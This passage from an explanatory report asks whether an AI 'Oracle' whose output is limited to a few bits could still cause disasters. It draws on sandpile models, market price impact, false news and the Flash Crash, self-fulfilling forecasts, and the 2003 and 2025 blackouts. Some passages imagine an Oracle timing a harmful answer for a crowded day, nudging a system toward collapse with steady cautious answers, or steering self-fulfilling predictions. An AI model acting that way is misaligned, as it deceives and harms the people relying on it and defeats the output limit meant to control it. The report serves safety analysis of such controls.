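Gathering the knowledge takes far more information, because each site has four possible heights and describing the whole grid may take up to two million bits. An error of one grain can also make the prediction wrong. If the full site at the right-hand end of the second row in Dhar's example had held three grains instead of four, the avalanche would have stopped after two topplings. But the AI has to predict only one avalanche, which is much easier than predicting a long chain of chaotic events.

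Knowing only the shape of the grid helps much less. *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (de Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of Dhar's that gives the average avalanche size for each starting site once the pile has settled into its long-run behaviour. On a square grid of a million sites, a grain dropped in the middle causes about 74,000 topplings on average, compared with about 35,000 for a grain dropped at random. Someone can therefore roughly double the average by always aiming for the middle, without any bits from an AI.

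It may be enough to find a region that is ready to collapse. de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026), in *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model*, analyse a square block of full sites surrounded by sites that are not full. A grain that lands anywhere on the block makes every site in it topple once. The sites in its outer ring lose more grains than they receive, but those further in get back all four and remain full. If the grain landed further in, the smaller block inside the ring topples again, and so on toward the centre. For a block N sites wide, the average avalanche is

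(3N⁴ + 15N³ + 20N² − 8) / (30N) topplings.

In a block of nine sites, a grain causes ten topplings if it lands in the centre and nine if it lands anywhere else, an average of about 9.1. In a block 100 sites wide, the average is about 105,000. A grain at the edge causes 10,000 topplings, and one at the centre causes 171,700, only about 1.6 times the average.

Suppose such a block is one of 100 equal squares on a grid of a million sites. Naming the square takes about seven bits. Naming the best site within it takes another 13, but makes the expected avalanche only 1.6 times as large as dropping a grain at random in the square. A fully loaded block that large would be extremely rare in an ordinary sandpile, but the example shows that most of the useful information may be in the first few bits.

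An AI that knows nothing about the pile can only pick a site at random, and most sites trigger little. An informed AI with n bits of output can choose the best of 2ⁿ sites that people have listed in advance. If each site had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of starting a cascade of 10,000 events, as in the critical example above, a yes-or-no answer would raise the chance to about 1.6 per cent. With ten bits, at least one of the 1,024 listed sites would almost certainly start such a cascade. Nearby sites in a real system often belong to the same loaded region, so a list of neighbours would offer less choice than this calculation suggests.

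### Controlling avalanches

Most researchers studying how to control sandpiles have wanted to make avalanches smaller. Their results also show what someone who wanted larger avalanches could do, and how much work prevention takes.

The controller that Noël and colleagues study sets only how often a new grain lands on a full node and starts a cascade. It cannot change the network or the toppling rule. In simulations with a million nodes, where 5 per cent of moving grains disappeared, starting a cascade with 99 per cent of new grains made large cascades rarer but caused many more small ones. Very large cascades became more common when only 5 per cent of new grains started one.

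The difference follows from their equations. In the long run, as many grains must disappear as arrive, so the average number of topplings per added grain is 1/(3ε), or about 6.7, whatever the controller does. If almost every grain starts a cascade, the average cascade has about 6.7 topplings. If only one grain in 20 does, the average is about 133. The branching ratio is about 0.79 under the first strategy and 0.99 under the second, and it approaches one as the controller triggers fewer cascades.

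Frequent small cascades are not always worthwhile. Noël and colleagues assume that each step without a cascade brings a benefit and that the harm from a cascade rises faster than its size. In two of their examples, the policy with the least net harm let about 24 per cent of grains start a cascade in one and about 38 per cent in the other. They suggest that similar tradeoffs apply to forest fires, and to small blackouts if power grids behave like sandpiles.

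An AI could use this control in reverse. Suppose operators ask an Oracle every day whether to allow a small, local failure, and it always says no. Each answer looks cautious, but in this model the answers together bring the system closer to criticality. The Oracle never has to vary its answer. Designers could discover the danger by working out the long-term effects of a constant "no", but only if they have a realistic model of how the system loads itself.

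Other controllers choose which avalanches to set off. Cajueiro and Andrade (2010), in *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models*, use a controller to protect one region in a version of the model where sand moves only downhill. When the next grain is likely to land in that region, the controller simulates the grain landing on each site there. If a simulated avalanche reaches a chosen size, the controller empties the site that would start it, which causes a smaller avalanche now.

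This greatly reduced the number of large avalanches, although the copy left out sand arriving from elsewhere. The controller had to intervene about 0.32 times per step when the chosen size was four, and 0.12 times when it was eight. Cajueiro and Andrade also tried a controller that checked the region just as often but set off full sites blindly. This reduced large avalanches only slightly, because the controller hit the right sites only by luck. The difference is direct evidence that knowledge makes a trigger more effective, although here the aim was to prevent large avalanches. In a region 64 sites wide, naming a site takes 12 bits, and the controller has to keep naming new sites to maintain the protection.

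In a March 2026 study, de Jongh and colleagues ask how much a single act of prevention can achieve. Their controller observes a full square block and may empty one site before a grain lands at random on the block. In any block at least five sites wide, the best site to empty is in the third ring from the centre. Emptying the centre would prevent the largest avalanches but affect few others, while emptying a site near the edge would affect more avalanches but reduce them less.

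Emptying the best-placed site reduces the average avalanche by 22 per cent in a block three sites wide, but by only 7 per cent in a block five wide and 1.5 per cent in a block ten wide. In a large loaded region, one grain can set off a huge avalanche that emptying a single site would do almost nothing to prevent.

Steady prevention works much better. In the November study, the controller sees the whole pile and may remove one grain, for a fixed penalty, before each new grain arrives. It aims to minimise the long-run total of penalties and topplings. For a line of sites, de Jongh and colleagues prove that the best policy is to keep clearing a stretch in the middle, which should be shorter if the penalty is larger. On a line of 99 sites with no control, the average avalanche has about 842 topplings. Clearing all but the ten sites at each end cuts the average to about two, but requires removing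 a grain in about 90 per cent of steps.

For a two-dimensional grid, De Jongh and colleagues prove when it is best never to intervene, but they do not have a full set of best policies for lower intervention penalties. On a grid of a million sites, doing nothing is best only if the penalty for removing one grain is at least as large as the penalty for about 74,000 topplings. Long-run policies are also hard to compute. They note that an earlier study by Cajueiro and Andrade calculated an exact one only for a grid of 16 sites, because the number of possible piles grows exponentially with the number of sites. Setting off just the next avalanche does not require this calculation.

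### Chosen triggers and accidental ones

Triggering a cascade can therefore take very few bits, or none if almost any disturbance is enough to start one. In that case, the single-message limit described earlier offers little protection.

A system that one small input can bring down is also vulnerable to accidental disturbances, and real systems are disturbed constantly by equipment faults, mistakes and bad weather. If a system receives a thousand such disturbances a day, an AI that picks the best of 1,024 places to disturb it causes roughly what chance would cause within about a day. The AI is responsible for the timing of the failure, but the system would have failed soon anyway.

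The comparison changes if dangerous disturbances are rare. Suppose only one site in a million can start a disaster, and ten disturbances a year land at random. A disturbance would hit that site about once every 100,000 years on average, whereas a perfectly informed AI could name it at once with 20 bits. A limit on output is valuable here, as it was for the million-code lock. Limiting output therefore protects best in systems that ordinary accidents rarely bring down. It protects less where accidents often cause disasters, but the AI also adds less to the danger there.

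An AI can still cause more harm in a fragile system than a random trigger would, by choosing when to act. The harm from an avalanche depends on who is below it as well as how much snow falls. If a slope is loaded all winter and the road below it is crowded on only one day of the year, an accidental avalanche will probably miss that day. An Oracle that people consult every morning could give harmless answers until that day, then give one that leads someone to trigger the avalanche. Choosing one day out of 365 conveys about 8.5 bits, even if each answer is only yes or no.

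The AI's ability to choose the place matters for a similar reason. Ordinary disturbances may never reach a well-protected site, so a long record without accidents is weak evidence of what would happen if someone followed an instruction to disturb it. The total number of topplings is harder to increase than the size of a single cascade. In the network that Noël and colleagues study, a controller can save up topplings for one enormous cascade but cannot raise the average number per grain. After a large cascade, the system needs time to load again.

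Reducing the stored energy protects against both accidents and deliberate triggers. Ski resorts do this by setting off small avalanches while nobody is on the slope.

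## Financial markets

A narrow-output AI could influence a financial market if somebody trades on its answer, or if the answer becomes news and changes what many traders do. A single trade usually has a modest effect that economists can estimate in advance. A short message can move a whole market within minutes, but if the message is false, the price usually returns to its earlier level almost as fast.

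### The price impact of trades

Buying a share tends to raise its price and selling tends to lower it, because each order uses up some of the offers on the other side of the market. Traders call this effect price impact. For large orders, the average impact follows what researchers call the square-root law:

price move = Y × σ × √(Q / V).

Here Q is the order size, V is the market's total daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move), and Y is a constant close to 1.

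Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2 per cent and somebody buys 1 per cent of its daily volume. Under the square-root law with Y equal to 1, the price rises by about 0.2 per cent, which is 2 per cent times the square root of 0.01. If the market trades $1 billion of the share each day, the order costs $10 million. Moving the price by 0.4 per cent would take $40 million, because an order has to be four times as large to have twice the effect.

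Under the law, small orders therefore move the price more than in proportion to their size. If a full day's volume moves the price by 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of that volume moves it by 0.2 per cent, ten times as much as it would if impact were proportional to size.

The most thorough test used eight years of data covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured how price impact grew with order size in 2,299 datasets, each covering one share over about four years. An exact square root means an exponent of 0.5. The average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method. The constant Y averaged 0.84, which would reduce the move in the example to about 0.17 per cent.

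*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The data were anonymous, so Vasaikar had to infer which small trades belonged to the same large order. A square root fitted the data much better than a straight line, although the constant was lower, at 0.69 before correcting for bias and 0.34 after.

An order can have this effect even if the buyer has no special knowledge. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) shuffled the traders' identities in the Tokyo data to create artificial large orders out of trades by unrelated people. These obeyed the same law as the real ones. Maitrier and colleagues conclude that the impact is mostly mechanical and does not come from other traders guessing that the buyer knows something.

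Researchers still dispute why the law takes this form. One recent theory derives it from the fact that price changes are nearly uncorrelated over time. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that the theory requires the market to recognise which anonymous trades come from the same participant, which they find implausible. They accept the law itself, which holds across many kinds of market for orders of up to about a tenth of the daily volume. Whether the buyer trades quickly or slowly makes little difference to the impact, which fades once the buyer stops.

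A price change of 0.2 per cent is small compared with the share's ordinary daily movements. If those movements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the order raises the chance that the share ends the day higher from 50 to about 54 per cent. An order for a tenth of the daily volume raises it to about 62 per cent. An Oracle could specify either trade in about ten bits, nine to pick one of 500 companies and one to say whether to buy or sell. Either trade changes the odds only slightly, and whoever follows the advice has to supply the money.

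### When liquidity disappears

The square-root law describes an average, and it depends on other traders replacing the offers that a large order uses up. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) tested this by removing features of a market one at a time. The law still held after most of these changes, but it broke down when traders no longer split large orders into small ones, or when nobody replaced the used-up offers.

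A similar event, the Flash Crash, took place in the United States on 6 May 2010. In the official report that September, the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission traced the order they considered most important. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

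The market was already fragile because of worries about Greek government debt. Offers to buy these contracts had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $2.65 billion. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began to sell them, much of the time to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

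By 2:45 p.m., offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The contracts' price had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. The exchange's safety system then stopped trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The disturbance had meanwhile spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Most were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m.

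CME Group, which runs the exchange, argued that the order did not cause the crash because it was only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume in these contracts. Under the square-root law, with a volatility of 2 per cent, the expected fall would be about 0.23 per cent, less than a twentieth of what happened. The order's small size is also what one would expect if it was a trigger and the missing buyers turned a small fall into a large one. How much the fund's program contributed remains uncertain, because other explanations give more weight to the high-frequency traders or to Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later admitted placing deceptive orders.

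The same fund company had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months. That time it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, and there was no crash. The company's decision to sell in May could have been encoded in one bit, but how far the market fell and which shares briefly traded for a cent depended on the program's rule, the state of the market and the reactions of thousands of other traders.

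### False messages and true ones

Words can move prices without anyone placing a large order first. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a 12-word message saying that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The main American share indices fell by about 1 per cent within about three minutes, temporarily cutting the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by about $136 billion. The Associated Press and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered within a few more minutes.

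A false headline on 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. Share prices had been falling for days because of new American tariffs. That morning an interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett gave a noncommittal reply. Social media accounts and then news organisations reported that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7 per cent earlier in the day, rose until it was up 3.4 per cent. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the increase was gone within about half an hour of the first reports. The index ended the day down 0.2 per cent.

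Two days later, Trump actually announced a 90-day pause for most countries. The S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent that day and lost about 3.5 per cent the next, so most of the gain remained. The two messages had nearly the same content and both produced an immediate jump, but only the second changed the tariffs that companies would have to pay, which gave traders a reason to keep paying the higher prices.

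True news can be more confusing when it leaves out important details. On 2 December 2026, American government agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some of the cryptography now in use. Eight technology companies urged organisations to move to newer standards (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). That night Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that the discoveries affected two widely used methods. Bitcoin uses one of them to authorise payments. By the next morning, Bitcoin's price had fallen by up to 14 per cent, from about $59,300 to $50,900 (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*).

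Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain themselves until Saturday 5 December, when a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) confirmed that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses but said that these were not an immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin had dropped below $42,000 hours earlier, as Cabral (2026) reported in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*. The statement raised the price from about $43,300 to $44,700 within three minutes, but the gain had disappeared by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

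It is hard to say how much of the week's fall came from the warnings. Bitcoin had been losing value since September, and traders noticed that coins had been moved out of four wallets untouched since about 2010. Borrowing made the fall worse. When the price drops too far, exchanges automatically sell the holdings of people who bought with borrowed money, which pushes the price down further and can force other borrowers to sell. 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report using figures from the news site CoinDesk, puts these forced closures at $4.48 billion in 24 hours, including $3.66 billion of bets that prices would rise.

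None of these messages needed many bits. Ten bits are enough to pick one of a thousand prepared headlines. The 2013 message was effective because it came from the Associated Press, and Prince's posts mattered because he had seen information that his readers had not. An Oracle might acquire the same kind of authority. If people publicly asked a trusted Oracle whether Bitcoin's cryptography was broken, a one-bit "yes" might cause a panic. The same answer given privately to three researchers would affect the market only through what they did next.

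### Are markets chaotic or critical?

The evidence is mixed on whether markets are permanently on the edge of collapse, as these episodes could suggest. The evidence that markets are chaotic is weaker. AI Impacts judges that they probably are to some extent, because so many people interact in them, but it offers no measurement. The economist David Hsieh looked for chaos in American share prices in *Chaos and Nonlinear Dynamics* (1991). He found that price changes were not independent of one another, mostly because calm and turbulent periods tend to last. He did not find a simple deterministic rule that would let someone calculate which small push leads to which later price.

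The evidence that markets amplify their own movements is better. Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008), in *Stock price jumps*, compared rapid movements in American shares with several news feeds. They found far more jumps than news could explain, and that unusually large trades did not explain them either. They suggested that most jumps happen when offers briefly run out, so that an ordinary order moves the price a long way. If so, the Flash Crash was an extreme example of something that happens on a small scale all the time.

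A missing news story is by itself weak evidence that a price jump began within the market, since traders may be reacting to something the news feed left out. *Exogenous and endogenous price jumps belong to different dynamical classes* (Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2022) also found a difference in the price movements themselves. In five years of data on 300 shares, jumps after news usually came abruptly. Before jumps without news, price movements grew faster and faster, and afterwards they took longer to calm down, as one would expect if traders were increasingly reacting to one another.

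For large daily moves in whole markets, news seems to matter more. In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) collected newspaper explanations for thousands of such days in many countries. Journalists attributed most of them to identifiable events, such as government policy or economic figures. However, journalists have to write something about a large fall even when they don't know the cause, so this method probably overstates the role of news.

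Researchers have measured how close markets are to criticality by estimating their branching ratio, the average number of further small price changes that one price change directly causes. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, found that the ratio for S&P 500 futures rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to at least 0.7 from 2007. At 0.7, a price change caused by something outside the market starts a chain of 3.3 changes on average, including itself. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, allowed for reactions over much longer periods and found a ratio close to 1 throughout, which would make the market critical or nearly so.

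Filimonov and Sornette replied in 2015 that the method can produce values near 1 for a system that is far from critical, for example if the normal level of activity changes during the day. The disagreement matters a lot in practice, because the average chain has 3.3 events at a ratio of 0.7 and 100 at 0.99. Even a ratio of 1 would not mean that any order could cause a crash, because most chains in a critical system end almost immediately. The events in these studies are also price changes of only a fraction of a per cent, some up and some down.

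Markets appear to amplify some inputs strongly, though how strongly varies over time. An AI looking for a trigger would gain more from knowing when offers are scarce and many traders have borrowed heavily than from a long-range price forecast. Other traders watch for the same conditions because they could lose money in a crash.

### Answers that make themselves true

An AI can also influence a market by answering a question about it correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the problem with an Oracle that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the companies' profits are fixed numbers from 0 to 25. If people do see it, customers and investors respond, and the profit becomes

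0.7 × original profit + 0.6 × predicted profit.

Take a company that would earn 6 if the Oracle said nothing. If the Oracle publishes a prediction of 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong because people believed it. To be right, the Oracle has to publish a number p that satisfies

p = 4.2 + 0.6p,

which gives p = 10.5. A prediction of 10.5 produces a profit of exactly 10.5, although the company would have earned only 6 if left alone.

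Armstrong and O'Rourke used the experiment to test a different safety design, the counterfactual Oracle. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the Oracle's answer, and an automatic system compares it with what happens. The Oracle earns a reward only on those occasions, so influencing readers does not increase its reward. A small neural network trained this way learned to predict the original profits perfectly. Its published predictions were still wrong, because companies earned 30 per cent more than predicted when people saw the predictions.

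The low-bandwidth Oracle, limited to a short list of answers, lacks this protection because people always see its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore propose a condition for safe questions called "top answer preserving". The answer that would be best if the Oracle stayed silent must still be best after it answers.

Suppose the Oracle is asked which of two companies will earn more, and without an answer A would earn 10 and B would earn 9. If being named adds 0.5 to a company's profit, A earns more whichever company the Oracle names, and the question meets the condition. If being named adds 2, either answer would be correct, because naming A makes it earn 12 to B's 9, and naming B makes it earn 11 to A's 10. A reward for accuracy then gives the Oracle no reason to prefer one answer, so it can use this one-bit choice for any other purpose.

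The Oracle has even more freedom with the fictional companies. Suppose it must name the company that will earn the most and predict that company's profit, while the other companies earn their original amounts. If the Oracle publishes the self-consistent number, the company it names can reach 1.75 times its original profit. Any company whose original profit was 15 or more can therefore overtake the leader's 25. The Oracle could make any of these 11 companies, out of 26, the correct answer.

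The single-message limit described earlier does not protect against such cases. It helps only with outcomes that are unlikely under every fixed answer, and here each company is likely to win if the Oracle always names it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider the worst questions to be those where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely.

An Oracle asked which company's shares will do best over the next week may or may not be able to make its answer come true. With 500 companies, independent price movements and a daily volatility of 2 per cent, the best performer would typically gain about 14 per cent more than the average. If only a few investors act on the answer, their purchases might raise the share's price by 0.2 per cent, which would put it first only if it was almost there already. By the square-root law of price impact, lifting an average share to the top through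 trades alone would take about 46 days of its normal volume, far more than the law has been shown to cover. If the whole market trusts the Oracle, however, other investors may raise the price at once without waiting for those trades.

Computer scientists have since developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a predictor "performatively stable" if it predicts best under the conditions that its own use creates. In the example, 10.5 is the stable prediction. They proved that designers can reach a stable predictor by repeatedly retraining on the latest results, provided that predictions do not affect outcomes too strongly and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Starting from 6, the company's successive predictions would be 7.8, 8.88, about 9.53 and so on, and the gap to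 10.5 would shrink by 40 per cent each time. If each extra unit of predicted profit added more than one unit of actual profit, the predictions would grow without limit.

A stable prediction may still be harmful. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Whether a trusted Oracle predicted that such a bank would survive or that it would fail, the prediction would come true, so the Oracle could destroy the bank with an accurate prediction.

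Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy may even encourage inaccurate forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not the one the forecaster would believe after publishing it. One reason is that a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. If announcing a 95 per cent chance that a bank will fail makes failure almost certain, while a reassuring forecast leaves the bank's future in doubt, the alarming forecast can score better.

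### Corrections, halts and adaptation

It is hard to turn a sudden price move into a chosen result, mainly because other people can profit by correcting a wrong price. When a false story pushes a share price too low, anyone who knows the story is false can buy shares and wait for the price to recover. These traders act as the competing controllers described earlier, and they don't need to know who started the story or why.

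Traders need some way to check a report. Reporters at the White House could see within minutes that there had been no explosion, and officials could deny the tariff report just as quickly. But in December 2026, nobody outside a small group knew which cryptographic methods were affected, so traders who thought the panic was excessive could not prove it. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) describes how executives and other prominent people offered alarming interpretations in the absence of this information. OpenAI researchers denied a rumour that the company had a method that would let ordinary computers match quantum computers at the relevant mathematics. An Oracle's answer may be just as hard to check if it rests on knowledge that people don't have.

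Trading halts give people time to do the checking. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced a price band for each share, usually 5 per cent either side of its recent average for the largest companies. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes. The whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The 7 per cent limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Bitcoin trades at all hours on exchanges around the world, with no halt common to them all.

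Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 separate pauses in American shares and funds made some funds hard to value, because the shares they held had stopped trading. In January 2016, China introduced a system that paused its stock market after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after 7 per cent. On the system's fourth day, investors hurried to sell before they lost the chance, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators abandoned the system that night. An AI that understood these rules might be able to predict a halt, but halts at least give people time to think before a fall runs its full course.

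Repeated steering is harder still because traders adapt. AI Impacts suggests that markets are better thought of as "anti-inductive", meaning that patterns tend to disappear once people notice them. If a share always rose on Friday, traders would buy it on Thursday, and the rise would move to Thursday or vanish. Similarly, if an Oracle's answers regularly moved prices, traders would try to guess the next answer and act before it came. If its alarming answers kept proving false, traders would stop reacting to them. Sabin warns that a series of exaggerated scares about AI and computer security may already be having this effect, and that people may ignore a justified warning.

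A false message therefore works best once, and for a short time, but that is enough to do lasting damage. If an exchange sells people's holdings at the bottom of a fall, they do not get them back when the price recovers, and a bank that closes during a panic may never reopen. A brief fall could be enough for an AI that wanted to cause losses and did not care who suffered them. If it wanted one particular company to fail, or a price to stay low for a year, it would have to keep persuading people who could make money by finding out that the message was false.

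## Power grids

In a power grid, machines do most of the correcting that traders do in a market, and they do it within seconds. A small disturbance to a healthy grid therefore has almost no lasting effect. A grid already under strain is more vulnerable, because the equipment that protects its lines and power stations can spread a failure by disconnecting them one after another.

### How a grid stays in balance

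Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to supply almost exactly as much as customers are using at every moment. According to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grids, a large grid behaves like a single machine in which all the generators turn together. They normally produce alternating current at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second. If customers use more power than the stations supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation and the frequency falls, while if they use less, it rises. Anyone who measures the frequency can therefore see whether supply matches demand.

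When a large power station suddenly stops, the other generators slow down slightly. Their heavy rotating parts release energy as they slow, which limits the fall in frequency for the first few seconds. Many electric motors also slow down and use less power. Devices called governors, which work like a car's cruise control, detect the fall and increase the output of the remaining stations. Together these effects stop the fall within about a minute, but a central computer has to bring the frequency back to 60 hertz, which it does over the next ten minutes or so by sending new instructions to power stations. Operators then arrange fresh reserves in case another station fails.

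The largest North American grid, the Eastern Interconnection, covers most of the continent east of the Rocky Mountains. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) gives its median response to disturbances in 2024 as 2,321 megawatts per 0.1 hertz. A sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts, the output of a large power station, would therefore lower the frequency by about

(1,000 / 2,321) × 0.1 = 0.043 hertz,

which is 0.07 per cent of its normal value. In the same proportion, a change of one megawatt would move the frequency by about 0.00004 hertz. NERC's target for ordinary variation from one minute to the next on this grid is 0.018 hertz, about 400 times as much. Smaller grids are more sensitive. By NERC's 2021 figures, the same loss moves the frequency about three times as far in Texas, which has its own grid.

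Large disturbances happen often enough to test these controls. In July 2024, a fault caused data centres in the Eastern Interconnection to stop drawing about 1,500 megawatts at once. NERC's *Incident Review* records that the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and returned to 60 in about four minutes. The American Public Power Association (2026), citing NERC's latest assessment, reported that data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025. The assessment found that the grid was still reliable but its margin for error was shrinking.

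The governors are an automatic version of the competing controllers described earlier. For the first few seconds after a power station stops, frequency readings from different places jump about so much that NERC calls the event "chaotic". In one recording from the Eastern Interconnection, however, the readings settled within 20 seconds. The governors shrink small differences that would keep growing in a chaotic system. As long as the power stations have output in reserve, a small input has no obvious way to grow into a large disturbance.

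### The single-failure rule and cascades

Even if total supply matches demand, the power has to reach customers without overloading the lines. Electricity spreads across all the available routes at once, so when one line disconnects, its power immediately moves to the others. Operators therefore follow a rule called N−1, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one component, such as a line or a generator. After a failure, the operators have to adjust the grid so that it could survive another.

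Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 units of power. If the city uses 180 units, each line carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is safe. If a second fails before anyone reduces the load, the last line has to carry 180 and disconnects too. If the city instead uses 210 units, each line carries 70, well below its limit, but a single failure would put 105 units on each of the others and start a cascade. The rule therefore requires the operators to keep the load at or below 200 units.

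The disconnections are usually deliberate. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and may touch a tree or suffer permanent damage. Automatic devices disconnect lines and generators before they are seriously damaged. This protects each component but puts more load on the rest of the grid. Cascades can also spread in ways other than overloads, as happened in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

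### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Official inquiries have reconstructed two of the largest blackouts in detail. The table's figures for 2003 come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) and *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Its figures for 2025 come from *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a review by the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), and from the trade publication Digital Substation.

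| | August 2003 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Parts of eight American states and Ontario | Mainland Spain and Portugal |
| People affected | About 50 million | Nearly 60 million |
| Demand lost | 61,800 megawatts | About 31,500 megawatts |
| Time from first critical failure to blackout | About 70 minutes | About half a minute |
| Time to restore power | Up to four days in the United States; over a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 to 17 in Spain |

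The 2003 blackout began in Ohio. Soon after 2 p.m., the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy failed, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise they were no longer receiving alarms. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines failed after touching trees that the utility had allowed to grow too tall. All three were carrying less than their rated maximum. The regional coordinator, which should have noticed the problem, was having trouble with its own analysis software.

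The Task Force simulated the grid as it was just before the first of these lines failed and found that it could have survived any one of more than 800 failures. The grid became dangerous over the next hour, as more lines failed and the operators did not adjust it to compensate. The Task Force concluded that the operators could probably still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off some customers in northern Ohio. At about 4:06 p.m., another line disconnected and the failures began to spread uncontrollably. The cascade reached New York and Ontario within minutes and was over by about 4:13.

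The Task Force blamed the trees, a poor understanding of the grid, poor awareness of its condition that afternoon and inadequate support from the coordinators. The blackout might well not have happened if the trees had been shorter, the alarms had worked or the coordinator had seen what was happening.

The 2025 blackout was much faster. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, whose final report appeared in March 2026. The association's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, attributes the collapse to "many interacting factors" and calls it the first of its kind. The problem was excessive voltage, roughly the electrical equivalent of water pressure. Voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded, as they often are on sunny days when solar panels supply customers locally. Some generators and other equipment can lower it by absorbing what engineers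 call reactive power.

ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) traces unusual variations in voltage back to 10:30 that morning. Later, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings with an agreed procedure, but it also raised the voltage. Several conventional power stations were not controlling voltage as the rules required, and most renewable plants did not respond to voltage because they were not required to. Other equipment could have helped, but operators had to switch it on by hand, and about 42 per cent of its capacity was not connected when the crisis began. Spain also allowed its grid to run unusually close to the voltage at which generators disconnect.

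At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected. Two more groups disconnected 19 and 20 seconds later, bringing the total to about 2,000 megawatts, or roughly 6 per cent of the demand that Spain and Portugal eventually lost. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, explains that each disconnection made the voltage problem worse because the grid also lost that generator's voltage control. By 12:33:21, Spain and Portugal had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe and the main lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers as designed, to bring demand down to the remaining supply, but this could not correct the excessive voltage. The blackout was complete about eight seconds later.

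In both the 2003 and 2025 blackouts, the grid had met the single-failure rule earlier that day. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations had shown this for Spain and Portugal throughout the morning. The rule gives less protection when failures accumulate unnoticed, as in 2003, or when many generators share a weakness and disconnect almost together, as in 2025. Neither blackout required an attacker. According to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said the 2025 findings gave no sign of a cyber-attack.

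The grid had also been vulnerable, on and off, for months or years before the collapse, but once the first generators disconnected, nobody had time to intervene. Agora Energiewende, a German research organisation, notes that Spain had been through similar episodes before, when its safety margins were just wide enough. According to UKERC, the Spanish operator had already recognised that renewable plants should help control voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

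### Blackout sizes and criticality

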